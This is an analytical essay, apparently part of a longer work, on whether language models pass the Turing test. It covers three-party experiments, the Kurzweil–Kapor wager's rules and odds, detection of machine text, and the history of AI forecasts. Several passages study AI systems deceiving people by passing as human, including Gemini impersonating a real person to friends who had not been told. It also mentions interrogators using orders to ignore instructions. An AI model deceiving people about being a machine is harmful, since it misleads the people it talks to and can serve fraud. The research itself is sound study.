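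The Finnish experiment weakens this objection. Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the game that human players received and asked it to write the role prompt. They used its prompt in every game and added only an instruction to make each answer about as long as the human's. That instruction helped, since long messages are one sign that a player is a model. Still, ChatGPT 5.2 supplied the character and style that experimenters had to write for GPT-4.5. If larger experiments confirm the result, the need for a human author was a limitation of particular models, and removing it required no new principle.

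### Whether a short test rewards style

Four questions are enough to show how somebody writes, but they reveal little about what the person understands. A critic can therefore object that the machines passed by imitating how people write. Two findings support this objection. Interrogators gave style as their reason more often than any other, and a prompt that mostly changes style had a large effect. The Finnish interrogators even did worse than chance when they relied on language.

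Jones and Bergen reply that the wrong style can give a machine away, but the right style is not enough for it to pass. In a three-party test, the machine competes with a real person who also writes informally, and to pass it must seem more human than that person about half the time. A machine that used the right slang but could not follow the conversation would usually lose.

The reply is right about the minimum a machine needs. The models in TuringHotel also had prompts that gave them a personality, and they remained recognisable in several ways. But a machine that passes may still not match people in everything else. If both witnesses answer a few easy questions sensibly, the interrogator has little except style to tell them apart. Most interrogators made small talk, so this probably happened in many games. A win rate of 73% is strong evidence that the machine could keep up an ordinary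 conversation and that people preferred its manner, but weaker evidence about how it would handle hard questions.

### Differences that people miss

When people cannot tell a machine's text from a person's, the clues may be absent or people may be overlooking them. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to find out which. They collected explanations, from people and from language models, of characters' behaviour in short stories about irony, deception and misunderstanding. More than 3,800 participants then read a human answer and a machine answer to the same story. Some were asked to identify the human's answer and others the machine's. There was no conversation, so participants could not ask follow-up questions.

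Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy with d′, a score that is 0 for guessing and rises as people tell the two kinds of answer apart more reliably. Against GPT-4, people scored 1.36 when looking for the machine and 1.10 when looking for the human. Against GPT-5, the scores fell to 0.77 and 0.27. A score of 0.27 is slightly better than chance, corresponding to 55% to 58% correct depending on the convention for calculating d′.

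A simple statistical program using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors could still tell GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy, down from 98.3% for GPT-4. GPT-4's answers stood out mainly because they were too long. GPT-5's largely avoided this problem, but they had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors than people's. GPT-5 was also far better than people at recognising its own kind of answer, scoring about 2.0 on both tasks.

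Zhang and colleagues found something similar with word associations, which French had expected to expose machines. They showed people a word and a one-word association, and asked whether a person or a program had produced the association. People recognised 58% of the human associations and 47% of the machine ones, barely better than guessing. A simple program that learned from labelled examples did much better. So French was right that the associations differ, at least for the older models in this experiment, but an interrogator who relies on intuition will hardly notice the difference.

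Programs are not always better than people at telling humans from machines. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 misidentified the human answer more than half the time because it treated length as a sign of a human author. The small models in TuringHotel also did worse than the human participants. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used recordings of spoken conversations, people classified 73% correctly, while nine AI models averaged 45%.

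The passes in Jones and Bergen's study still count, because Turing asked for an average human interrogator and not a statistical program. But this evidence limits what a pass shows about the machine. Interrogators who cannot tell GPT-5 from a person may be missing measurable differences in the text because their attention is limited, and they might do better if they learned which features to look for. People do not seem to learn this quickly, though. When Zhang and colleagues told participants after each practice trial whether they had been right, the participants' later accuracy improved only slightly, and the improvement could have been due to chance.

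### Stronger models

ChatGPT 5.2 is the newest model in any of these three-party tests, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5 gives some reason to expect that newer models will be harder to recognise. But Zhang and colleagues found almost no connection between how well a model passed for human and how well it scored on standard measures of performance. For example, the photo-captioning program GIT scored higher for accuracy than BLIP, but people more often took BLIP's captions for a human's. A stronger model may also need a different persona prompt, because Jones and Bergen chose the one that worked best with GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B.

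## Whether a long test by expert interrogators would be passed

The longest three-party games that language models have clearly passed lasted fifteen minutes, and Jones and Bergen ran them with lay interrogators. The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor requires two hours with each witness. Nobody is known to have run a test like it, so the evidence comes from shorter experiments that made some of the conditions harder.

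### The rules of the wager

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out rules under which three interrogators each question four witnesses, one machine and three people, for two hours per witness. Each trial therefore involves 24 hours of interviews, eight per interrogator, and a session has at least three trials. In the fifteen-minute games, an interrogator typically sent about 11 messages to each witness. At that pace, an interrogator could send about 90 in two hours, and probably more, because interrogators in those games were handling two conversations at once.

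After the interviews, each interrogator says whether each of the four witnesses is a human or a machine and ranks them from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). To pass, the machine must convince at least two of the three interrogators that it is human. The median of its three ranks must also be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three human witnesses.

The rules do not require experts. A committee of three chooses the interrogators, with one member for each side and a third whose views fall between them. Kapor imagined a "smart judge bent on exposing" the machine, and Kurzweil also assumed a competent interrogator, so the committee would presumably look for capable people. The human witnesses must be strangers to the interrogators, and every witness may invent a life history.

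One definition in the rules could matter a great deal because it excludes anyone whose intelligence is enhanced by machine intelligence, including by using an external computer. Read literally, this stops the interrogators from using a statistical program to pick out the machine's writing, so they would have to notice the differences themselves.

### How a perfect imitator would fare

Suppose a machine imitates people so well that the interrogators can only guess, and that each of them marks exactly one of the four witnesses as the machine. (The rules do not oblige them to mark just one.) The machine then escapes each interrogator with probability 3/4, and the chance that it escapes at least two of them is

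3 × (3/4)² × (1/4) + (3/4)³ = 27/32 ≈ 0.84

The ranking is harder to pass. Ignoring ties, a perfect imitator is equally likely to finish in any of the four places, so it finishes in the top two half the time. With only three interrogators, ties between medians are fairly common, and the rules count them in the machine's favour, which raises the chance to 9/16, or about 56%. If the interrogators always give the lowest rank to the witness they call a machine, any machine that passes the ranking also passes on the verdicts, so a perfect imitator's chance of passing the whole trial is also about 56%.

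A perfect imitator would therefore fail nearly half its trials through bad luck, while a poor one would pass quite often. For example, if each interrogator picked out the machine half the time, twice as often as by guessing, and otherwise gave it one of the three higher ranks at random, the machine would still pass about 30% of its trials.

So one trial is weak evidence either way, and the rules do not specify how to combine the results of several. The table gives the chance of passing a session of three independent trials under three possible ways of combining the results.

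| Trials the machine must pass | Perfect imitator | Machine picked out half the time |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 18% | 3% |
| At least two | 59% | 22% |
| At least one | 92% | 66% |

Repeated attempts would also raise the chance of a pass. Kurzweil's side can call for sessions before the final one in 2029 if it pays for them, but the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, need not hold more than two of these. If there were three sessions in all, and a machine had to pass two of three trials in each, the perfect imitator would have about a 93% chance of passing at least one session, and the weaker machine about 52%. A machine that seemed more human than most people, as GPT-4.5 did in the five-minute games, would do better than the perfect imitator.

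### Where the bet stands

Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 in *By 2029 no computer*. If a computer passes the test before the end of 2029, Kurzweil wins and the money goes to the Kurzweil Foundation. Otherwise, Kapor wins and it goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. As of December 2026, no test session is publicly known to have taken place, and neither man is known to have conceded.

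When the Long Now Foundation asked in 2014 whether Eugene Goostman had settled the bet, Kapor replied "Not at all", according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Kurzweil agreed, and expected a long period of dubious claims that machines had passed. He does not seem to regard the recent passes as a win either, since La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reports that he still gives 2029 as the date, though he now thinks it may be conservative.

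### Games without a time limit

The best evidence that a machine can fail when interrogators take their time is the GPT-4 Turbo experiment in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025). At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, the researchers ran 37 games between the machine and a person, and another 37 between a man and a woman. Each participant played only once. The interrogators were not experts, and those who faced the machine could not come from computer science or philosophy.

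The interrogators identified the machine in 36 of the 37 games, after 14 minutes on average. In the games between a man and a woman, they were right only 16 times (43%) and took about 24 minutes. Under Turing's own criterion, the machine had to win as often as the men, but it won 3% of its games while the men won 57% of theirs.

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other experiments reported passes, but their results give this little support. After they controlled for the type of game, its length did not predict whether the interrogator was right, and the interrogators who finished within five minutes were all correct. More time may still help, because each interrogator stopped when she felt ready, and the difficult games may have run longer.

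The failure more likely resulted from the model's age and its instructions. The prompt required formal language in no more than two sentences, but also frequent grammatical errors, an odd combination for a student. It named the university but gave no information about life there, although the human witnesses came from the same campus as the interrogators.

Some of the Finnish games lasted more than an hour, but they moved slowly and had only about five questions each, too few to probe deeply. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had interrogators, expert or not, question a current model for an hour or more at an ordinary pace.

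### Practised readers

There is good evidence that some people can learn to recognise machine-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer asked five frequent users of language models to judge whether each of 300 articles was written by a person or a model. Their majority verdict was wrong about only one article, even though some of the machine-written articles had been paraphrased or written to sound human. People who seldom used language models did little better than guessing.

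This seems to conflict with Jones and Bergen, who found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made interrogators more accurate. But the interrogators in their five-minute games typically saw only four short, informal replies, whereas an article gives the reader hundreds of words of polished prose, enough for a model's habits to show. A long test would be somewhat closer to reading an article, since a witness who types for half of a two-hour interview at 40 words a minute will write about 2,400 words.

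A rough calculation shows how much the extra text could help. Take the d′ of 0.27, barely better than guessing, that people scored in Zhao and colleagues' experiment when they looked for the human answer beside GPT-5's. When clues are independent, d′ grows with the square root of their number, so 90 such answers would give

0.27 × √90 ≈ 2.6

An interrogator who combined them perfectly would be right between 90% and 96% of the time. Real interrogators would do worse, because the same clue, such as dense punctuation, recurs across answers, and people do not combine weak evidence well. In the fifteen-minute games, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate than the rest. Still, the calculation shows that a machine could be almost undetectable in any one reply and easy to detect over two hours.

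### Incentives and practice

Most participants in these experiments had little reason to try hard. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) compares an easy test with a stricter one. In the easy test, participants talked to a single witness, always a machine, for two minutes and received a fixed payment. In the stricter one, they took a quiz on the instructions and then talked to a person and a machine side by side for five minutes. If the interrogator in the stricter test was right, the interrogator and the human witness each earned an extra 50 cents, which doubled their pay.

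When the machine had a persona prompt, participants identified it 44% of the time in the easy test and 71% in the stricter one. Without the prompt, they identified it 68% and 93% of the time. We cannot infer the effect of the bonus from these gains, because the time limit, the quiz and the side-by-side comparison all changed with it. The gains also overstate the improvement in skill, because someone who trusts every witness scores zero in the easy test but has to choose one witness in the stricter test and will be right half the time by chance.

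The model, Llama 3.2 1B, was also about 400 times smaller than the Llama model that passed in Jones and Bergen's study. The bonus did not make the participants experts, and their most common topic was still the weather, which came up in 11 of the 31 games with the prompted model. Conversations on less routine subjects, including humour, logic and mathematics, had a higher success rate (83%), but there were too few to rely on.

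Playing more games does not seem to be enough practice. Rahimov and colleagues point out that interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiment became less accurate as they went on, though the decline was significant only among the paid participants. Those interrogators were not told whether they had been right, but feedback hardly helped Zhang and colleagues' participants. A serious interrogator could prepare far more thoroughly for the wager, spending weeks on French and Labiouse's plan of trying out questions on the model beforehand. She would certainly also try nonsense words and orders to ignore instructions, although builders can train a model to deal with both.

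### Imitating a particular person

A machine in a two-hour interview needs a life story, and Kurzweil expected an invented one to be hard to defend. The machine could instead use a real person's, and *Who are you?* describes an experiment that took roughly this approach.

In the Personal Imitation Game, an interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with someone she knows and with an impostor pretending to be that person. They discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules bar personal questions like what someone gave her for her birthday, which would end the game at once. When all the players were human, interrogators identified the real person in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not significantly better than guessing.

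The machine was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which impersonated the study's lead author. It received his 2,400-word autobiography, the results of a personality test, a description of his writing style and, before each reply, the 50 most relevant extracts from an archive of 434,085 messages. Nobody trained the model on this material. Twenty of his friends took part without being told a machine was playing.

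When a friend and the machine both pretended to be the author, the interrogator chose the machine in 7 of 10 rounds. The machine won 7 of 20 rounds against the author himself. Neither result differs reliably from chance, and the machine's true win rate against the author could be from about 18% to 57%. The author was also at some disadvantage because he had to keep up two conversations at once, while a separate copy of the machine handled each one.

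The friends' comments are more useful than the scores for judging a longer test. They said the machine overdid the author's style, with too many emojis and the same greeting three times in one conversation. It did not object when a friend called it incompetent, though the author would have argued. In another game the author mentioned New Orleans, where he and the interrogator had been to a bachelor party, and the machine received the remark but did not follow up on it. Such repetition would become more obvious over two hours, and instructions alone may not prevent it, since the prompt had explicitly forbidden repeated messages.

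Several conditions of the wager would make the test easier for a machine. The interrogators do not know any of the witnesses, so a machine could adopt the life of a willing stranger, and no interrogator would have memories to check its answers against. *Who are you?* cites another study, the Individual Turing Test, in which current methods failed to convince a person's acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

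The length of the test should not by itself make the machine's story inconsistent either. Two people typing steadily for two hours would produce about 5,000 words between them, much less than the 31,000 tokens that this system already read before each reply. A model could therefore have the whole interview in its input, though it might still fail to use the relevant parts, as it did with New Orleans.

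Interrogators can also ask about local places, but the UC San Diego students could do this and still usually chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human. A machine can avoid such questions by claiming to come from somewhere else. This works less well if the interrogators and all three human witnesses live in the same town, because a witness who claims to be from elsewhere stands out.

### Why a machine might fail

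If interrogators easily identified a machine in trial after trial of the wager's test in 2029, Kapor would have to rule out two other explanations before concluding that machines still lack something basic.

One explanation is that nobody had seriously tried. Companies train their models to be helpful assistants and to say that they are machines, which is close to the opposite of what the game requires. When Temtsin and colleagues looked for a suitable chatbot, they had to reject any that admitted to being a bot despite instructions to play a person. The experiments described here relied on prompts rather than training a model specifically for the game. Companies also have little reason to train one, since a model that can pass for a person for two hours would be very useful to fraudsters.

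The other explanation is that the test requires a machine to hide its strengths. Speed is the easier one to hide. The machine in the Personal Imitation Game almost always replied after about 25 seconds, close to the human median of 26, and nobody who suspected a machine mentioned its timing. A careful interrogator might notice such regular delays over two hours, but builders can vary them.

Knowledge is harder to hide, because the machine has to be ignorant in a believable pattern. A nurse who knows a lot about drug doses and nothing about the Hundred Years' War is ordinary. If she can also discuss Finnish grammar and contract law, she is a little unusual, and after 90 questions on 90 subjects the interrogator will know in detail what she does and doesn't know. People who pretend to be someone else have the same difficulty, so failing this way would not show that the machine was worse than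 a person at conversation.

Lack of effort is probably the best explanation for the failures seen so far. Changing the prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate in five-minute games, which would be surprising if the model lacked something basic. Even the failures in the Personal Imitation Game are ambiguous, since the prompt told the model to stay on topic, which may have discouraged it from arguing. But these games were all short, and a missing ability that rarely matters in fifteen minutes could still decide a two-hour test.

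Only a serious attempt to pass the test would show whether lack of effort is the problem. Developers could train a model on long conversations between people, have experienced interrogators question it, train it further on their verdicts, and repeat this with larger models. If the interrogators' accuracy kept falling towards chance, no new foundation would be needed. If it levelled off well above chance, whatever the developers tried, the case for a missing foundation would be much stronger.

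The reason a machine failed would also matter. An interrogator could invent a card game in the first half hour, teach it to every witness, and ask for a new strategy an hour later. Machines that consistently failed at this would lack an ability that people have. If interrogators mostly caught machines because the machines knew too much, the machines would have failed only at pretending to be human.

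*Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) turns 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games into a test in which language models act as the interrogators. A similar test using two-hour transcripts would help to show whether human experts had missed clues or whether the transcripts contained very few.

Researchers could test the demand for disguise separately by giving people the same task. Professors, for instance, could spend two hours pretending to be 19-year-olds who know only what a typical student knows, competing against real students while the same interrogators tried to identify the impostors. If the interrogators caught the professors as often as the machines, the machines' failure would not be evidence that they lack human experience or a theory of thought, because the professors would have failed as often despite having human experience and not needing a theory of thought.

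## How the predictions of both sides have fared

Nobody has run a long expert test yet, but many of the dates that people set for intelligent machines have passed, so we can check those predictions. Some were about the Turing test and others about chess or AI in general, and a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about another.

### What the optimists predicted

The most famous forecasts come from the first generation of AI researchers. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, which Herbert Simon delivered as a lecture in November 1957, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music of considerable aesthetic value. The lecture also predicted that in a "visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems that people can. The Conversable Economist blog post *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*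 (2020) treats this as part of a forecast for roughly the next ten years. But Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original texts of many early forecasts, points out that Simon gave no date for it.

Simon also wrote that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Lists of failed forecasts such as *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* date this to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says that people would keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment. However, people could keep those jobs even if machines could do all of them, as long as the machines were more useful elsewhere. So the context softens Simon's forecast about employment, but not the one about what machines would be able to do.

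The most extreme forecast may have been invented. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter did make errors in the article, calling Turing "Ronald" and writing that a robot named Shakey could explore the moon for months when it could hardly get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said he had agreed with a colleague's estimate of four to four hundred years, though Muehlhauser found no record of him saying so before 1981. It seems fairest to judge Minsky by what he published in 1967, which was also optimistic.

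| Forecast | Subject | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: machines win 30% of five-minute games | Turing test | About 2000 | Late, by an amount that depends on the reading |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | Chess | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | AI in general | 1980 | Wrong |
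| Minsky, 1967: the problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | AI in general | Within a generation, so by about 1997 | Wrong |
| Minsky as quoted in *Life*, 1970: a machine of average human intelligence | AI in general | 1973–1978 | Wrong, but he denied saying it |
| Kurzweil, 2002: a machine passes the test in his wager | Turing test | End of 2029 | Open |

Some forecasters postponed their dates as those dates approached. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, predicted in 1962 that machines would surpass people by 1978, but by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. Kurzweil's forecast has been much steadier. In his 2005 book, quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected a machine to pass the test by the end of the 2020s, and he still gives 2029.

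### Turing's forecast under several readings

In 1950, Turing expected machines to win 30% of five-minute games in about fifty years. No program fooled anyone at the Loebner contest in 2000, so on a strict reading he was wrong, though how wrong depends on what one accepts as evidence.

| What counts | First met | Compared with 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any contest, even with one topic for each witness | PC Therapist, 1991 (5 of 10 interrogators) | 9 years early |
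| A five-minute contest with any topic | Eugene Goostman, 2014 (10 of 30) | 14 years late |
| A controlled three-party study | GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B, 2025 | 25 years late |
| The same, with about 10^9 bits of storage | Not known to have happened | At least 26 years late |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts neither of the first two results, because the trials were too small to show how an average interrogator would do. In Goostman's case, the 95% confidence interval for the share of interrogators fooled runs from about 19% to 51%. A program that fools 20% of interrogators on average would fool ten or more out of 30 about 6% of the time. Goostman may well have reached Turing's figure, but ten fooled interrogators are weak evidence that it did. The controlled studies are the best test of Turing's prediction, because he made it about an average interrogator, and by their results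 it took 75 years to come true instead of 50.

The 30% mark is also easier to reach than it sounds. ELIZA reached 27% against the paid participants in Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiment. GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B both won more than 30% overall even without a persona prompt, though they fell slightly short of that mark against the students.

Turing's estimate of the storage needed for a 30% win rate could be much closer than the last row of the table and the size of Llama 3.1 405B suggest. In the stricter test by Rahimov and colleagues, the small model Llama 3.2 1B won about 29% of its 31 games with a persona prompt. Its roughly one billion parameters take up about 1.6 × 10^10 bits when stored at 16 bits each, which is 16 times Turing's figure. At 4 bits each, they would take up four times his figure, though the model might then play worse.

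In the same passage, Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". That had not happened by 2000. AI companies now routinely describe their models as thinking, but philosophers still dispute the description.

Turing's 1952 estimate was too late, at least for short tests. He said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Interrogators in the five-minute games could ask whatever they liked, and machines won 27 years before his earliest date. His estimate could still prove right if he had a much longer or more expert interrogation in mind.

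### What the sceptics predicted

In his 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus wrote that no program could yet play even amateur chess, which fairly described the programs he knew about. People often misreport this as a claim that no computer would ever play good chess. When he lost a game to a new program, Mac Hack, in 1967, his opponents told the story as though it had refuted him. Muehlhauser, who expected to find the report unconvincing, concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He adds that Dreyfus encouraged misunderstanding by writing that "digital computers" could not do something when he meant computers programmed with the methods of the time.

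In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence, in which case it might get bored and prefer to talk about poetry. The program that beat Kasparov in 1997 could only play chess.

Claude Shannon's predictions fared better. At a panel discussion in 1961, he said that recognising patterns and translating languages efficiently might require a different type of computer, which he thought might be very hard to invent. He expected its functions to be spread over groups of components, so that no single transistor had a simple job that could be described. That is a good description of how neural networks differ from hand-written programs, although neural networks run on digital chips and did not need the new kind of hardware he had in mind.

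| Claim | Subject | Date given | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1952: at least 100 years before a machine stands a chance with no questions barred | Turing test | 2052 or later | Too cautious for short tests, open for long ones |
| Shannon, 1961: some tasks may need a new type of computer | AI in general | None | Right about the organisation, wrong about the hardware |
| Dreyfus, 1965: no program plays even amateur chess | Chess | None | A description of the time, not a forecast |
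| Hofstadter, 1979: no unbeatable chess program without general intelligence | Chess | None | Wrong |
| French, 1990: only a machine that has lived as people do can pass | Turing test | None | Wrong for short tests with lay interrogators |
| French, 2000: no machine without human experience can pass a rigorous test | Turing test | None | Open, because nobody has run the test he described |
| Kapor, 2002: no machine passes the test in his wager | Turing test | End of 2029 | Open |
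| Landgrebe and Smith, 2019: no computer can pass | Turing test | None | Wrong for short tests, open for long ones |

Only Turing and Kapor gave a date. Other sceptics were vaguer. In the early 1970s, for example, the philosopher Richard Purtill called it immensely improbable that any computer would play the full game in "the foreseeable future". It is hard to say when that period ends, but Purtill was right for about fifty years, which is probably long enough to cover it.

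### The collapses of funding

Governments began to cut their support for AI in the 1960s. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was expected soon. The US government then cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for the British government. He argued that methods that worked on toy problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities grew too fast. Britain ended its support for AI at all but two universities. In the United States, DARPA also reduced its AI funding around then, under pressure from Congress to fund research with a military purpose.

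Money returned in the 1980s, mainly for expert systems. One, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' orders and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. But expert systems were expensive to maintain and handled unfamiliar cases badly. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines could do the same work, and government funding fell again soon afterwards. A panel of researchers had already introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn against promising too much.

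Many sceptics concluded that AI goes through cycles of exaggeration and disappointment, and that the next wave of optimism would end the same way. Muehlhauser checked this view and found it only partly right. The period from 1956 to 1973 fits it best, but even then not everyone in the field was optimistic. A 1972 survey, taken before Lighthill published his report, covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Only 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, and 42% expected it to take more than 50.

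The 1980s fit the pattern less well, because the excitement was mostly about selling narrow programs. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. All three were based on extrapolating computing power and had little to do with expert systems. The collapse was therefore a failure of a product and an investment boom, and it provides very little evidence about forecasts of the Turing test.

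Funding was also a poor guide to which methods would work. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of what simple neural networks could not do, and funding for neural network research soon fell to almost nothing. More complicated networks of the same general kind later passed the short Turing test.

### Always about twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some sort of date. Armstrong converted each dated prediction to a single year for the arrival of human-level AI, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. He and Sotala then tested two popular beliefs about such forecasts.

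Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data do not support the belief that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. There is more support for the belief that forecasters always put AI about twenty years away, since 34 of the 95 forecasts (36%) put it 16 to 25 years ahead.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable forecasts. This widely repeated result comes from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority, so some forecasters, including Kurzweil and Good, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the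 error and blamed a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data. Armstrong then produced a new breakdown, which Grace published. In the table, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.

| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
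| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, and the people trying to build general AI were the most optimistic. They may have known more, or optimists may be more likely to choose such work. The data are not enough to tell, because only 15 of the 95 forecasts had failed by 2012 and most of the remaining dates were still in the future. The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in an edited version came from early AI scientists, one close circle of futurists and a single series of interviews. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise warns that there is limited evidence that the predicted date keeps receding.

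Even if forecasters do always say "twenty years", sceptics can't treat that as evidence that the forecast is wrong this time. People who keep repeating it will eventually be right, twenty years before the event. But the habit gives us no reason to believe them either.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", progress through hard work and money, from "insight", which requires unexpected new ideas. This is close to the distinction between engineering progress and new foundations. They thought people could predict grind fairly well, since even predicted release dates for video games are usually not absurdly wrong. Their example of something nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers.

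The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward, and experts have disagreed widely about AI's chances of solving such problems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of them by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. We would expect such a wide gap if insights are as hard to predict as Armstrong and Sotala thought.

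### A survey about the Turing test

Most surveys ask about human-level AI, but Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, also asked about the Turing test. They questioned 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median answers were a 10% chance of a pass by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

Machines passed the short test 15 years before the date by which the median respondent gave them even odds of passing. However, some respondents asked which version of the test was meant, and the researchers encouraged them to think of a one-hour version that simple chatbots could not exploit. The forecast for that version has not yet been settled. The survey had only 21 respondents, all from a conference that attracts optimists, so it does not represent AI researchers in general.

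The respondents' views about how a machine would succeed have proved less accurate. They moved their predicted dates by only a few years when asked to imagine $100 billion in extra funding. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that many of them thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers. A few researchers did invent the transformer, but turning it into a machine that passes the test took an enormous amount of expensive computation. Most respondents also favoured designs that combined several techniques, but the machines that passed relied mainly on neural networks.

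One respondent expected Nobel-quality science to be easier for a machine than the Turing test, because a machine in the test would have to hide its superior abilities. That seems wrong for five-minute conversations but may be a good point about two-hour ones.

### Current forecasts for the harder tests

Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus the question in Kurzweil and Kapor's wager. In October 2025, the combined forecast of 525 users gave a machine an 85% chance of passing before 2030. That month, 175 users also had forecasts on a second question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which concerns a test in which everyone involved tries hard to expose the machine. Their central estimate was 10 May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. If the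 central estimate is a median, they thought a pass before 2030 only slightly more likely than not.

People betting play money on another site, Manifold, were much less confident that an AI would pass the wager's test by the end of 2029. In November 2025, two markets put the chance at 52% and 55%, according to Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. That is about 30 percentage points below the Metaculus figure for what should be the same event.

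The date in Manifold's *AGI When?* is harder to interpret. Traders bet on when a machine will be able to pass a high-quality adversarial test. The expected year was 2036 or 2038 in March 2026 and 2046 in May. This figure is a mean, and traders treat 2049 as including all later years, so the mean can be far from the year by which they think a pass is more likely than not. For example, if traders expected a pass either around 2030 or not until 2049 or later, a mean of 2046 would imply only about a 16% chance of the early date.

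A jump of eight years or more in two months probably does not reflect a change in what machines can do, since models kept improving. More likely, a few traders moved the price, or people became less sure that anybody would hold a suitable test. Several users of the market raised this doubt, and one argued that no company would train a model to deceive people as thoroughly as the wager requires, so Kurzweil would lose on a technicality. Because the forecasts also depend on whether a suitable test takes place, a low number does not necessarily mean that forecasters think machines lack the ability.

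### What a failed forecast can show

When a dated forecast fails, it shows that the date was wrong and the forecaster was too confident, but not that the goal is out of reach. No machine could play the imitation game well in 1970, but we would expect that whether machines were going to pass in 2025 or never. In chess, for example, Simon's forecast was wrong by thirty years, but a computer did eventually beat the world champion.

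Past forecasts also missed by amounts too different to be useful for correcting new ones. Simon predicted 10 years for chess and it took 40, four times as long, while Turing predicted 50 years and it took 75, one and a half times as long. In 2002, Kurzweil gave himself about 27 years. Multiplying that period by Turing's factor gives 2042, and by Simon's about 2110.

Famous failed predictions are also a biased sample. Muehlhauser notes that most early publications on AI made no prediction about the speed of progress, and cautious researchers had less reason to write one down. A collection like *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* includes only forecasts that turned out badly, so we cannot use it to estimate how often optimists are wrong.

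Bar-Hillel was wrong that no imaginable program could choose the right meaning of "pen", and Hofstadter was wrong about chess. Both men were too sure of what machines would need, but their errors do not show that machines can do everything else people have called impossible, or that present methods will be enough for a long expert test.

A single machine could refute the claim that no machine can pass the Turing test, but no amount of waiting can prove that claim. A prediction that a machine will pass one day, with no date given, has the opposite problem, because no failure counts against it. Kurzweil and Kapor avoided both problems by agreeing on a test and a deadline, and few others in this dispute have risked being proved wrong in this way.

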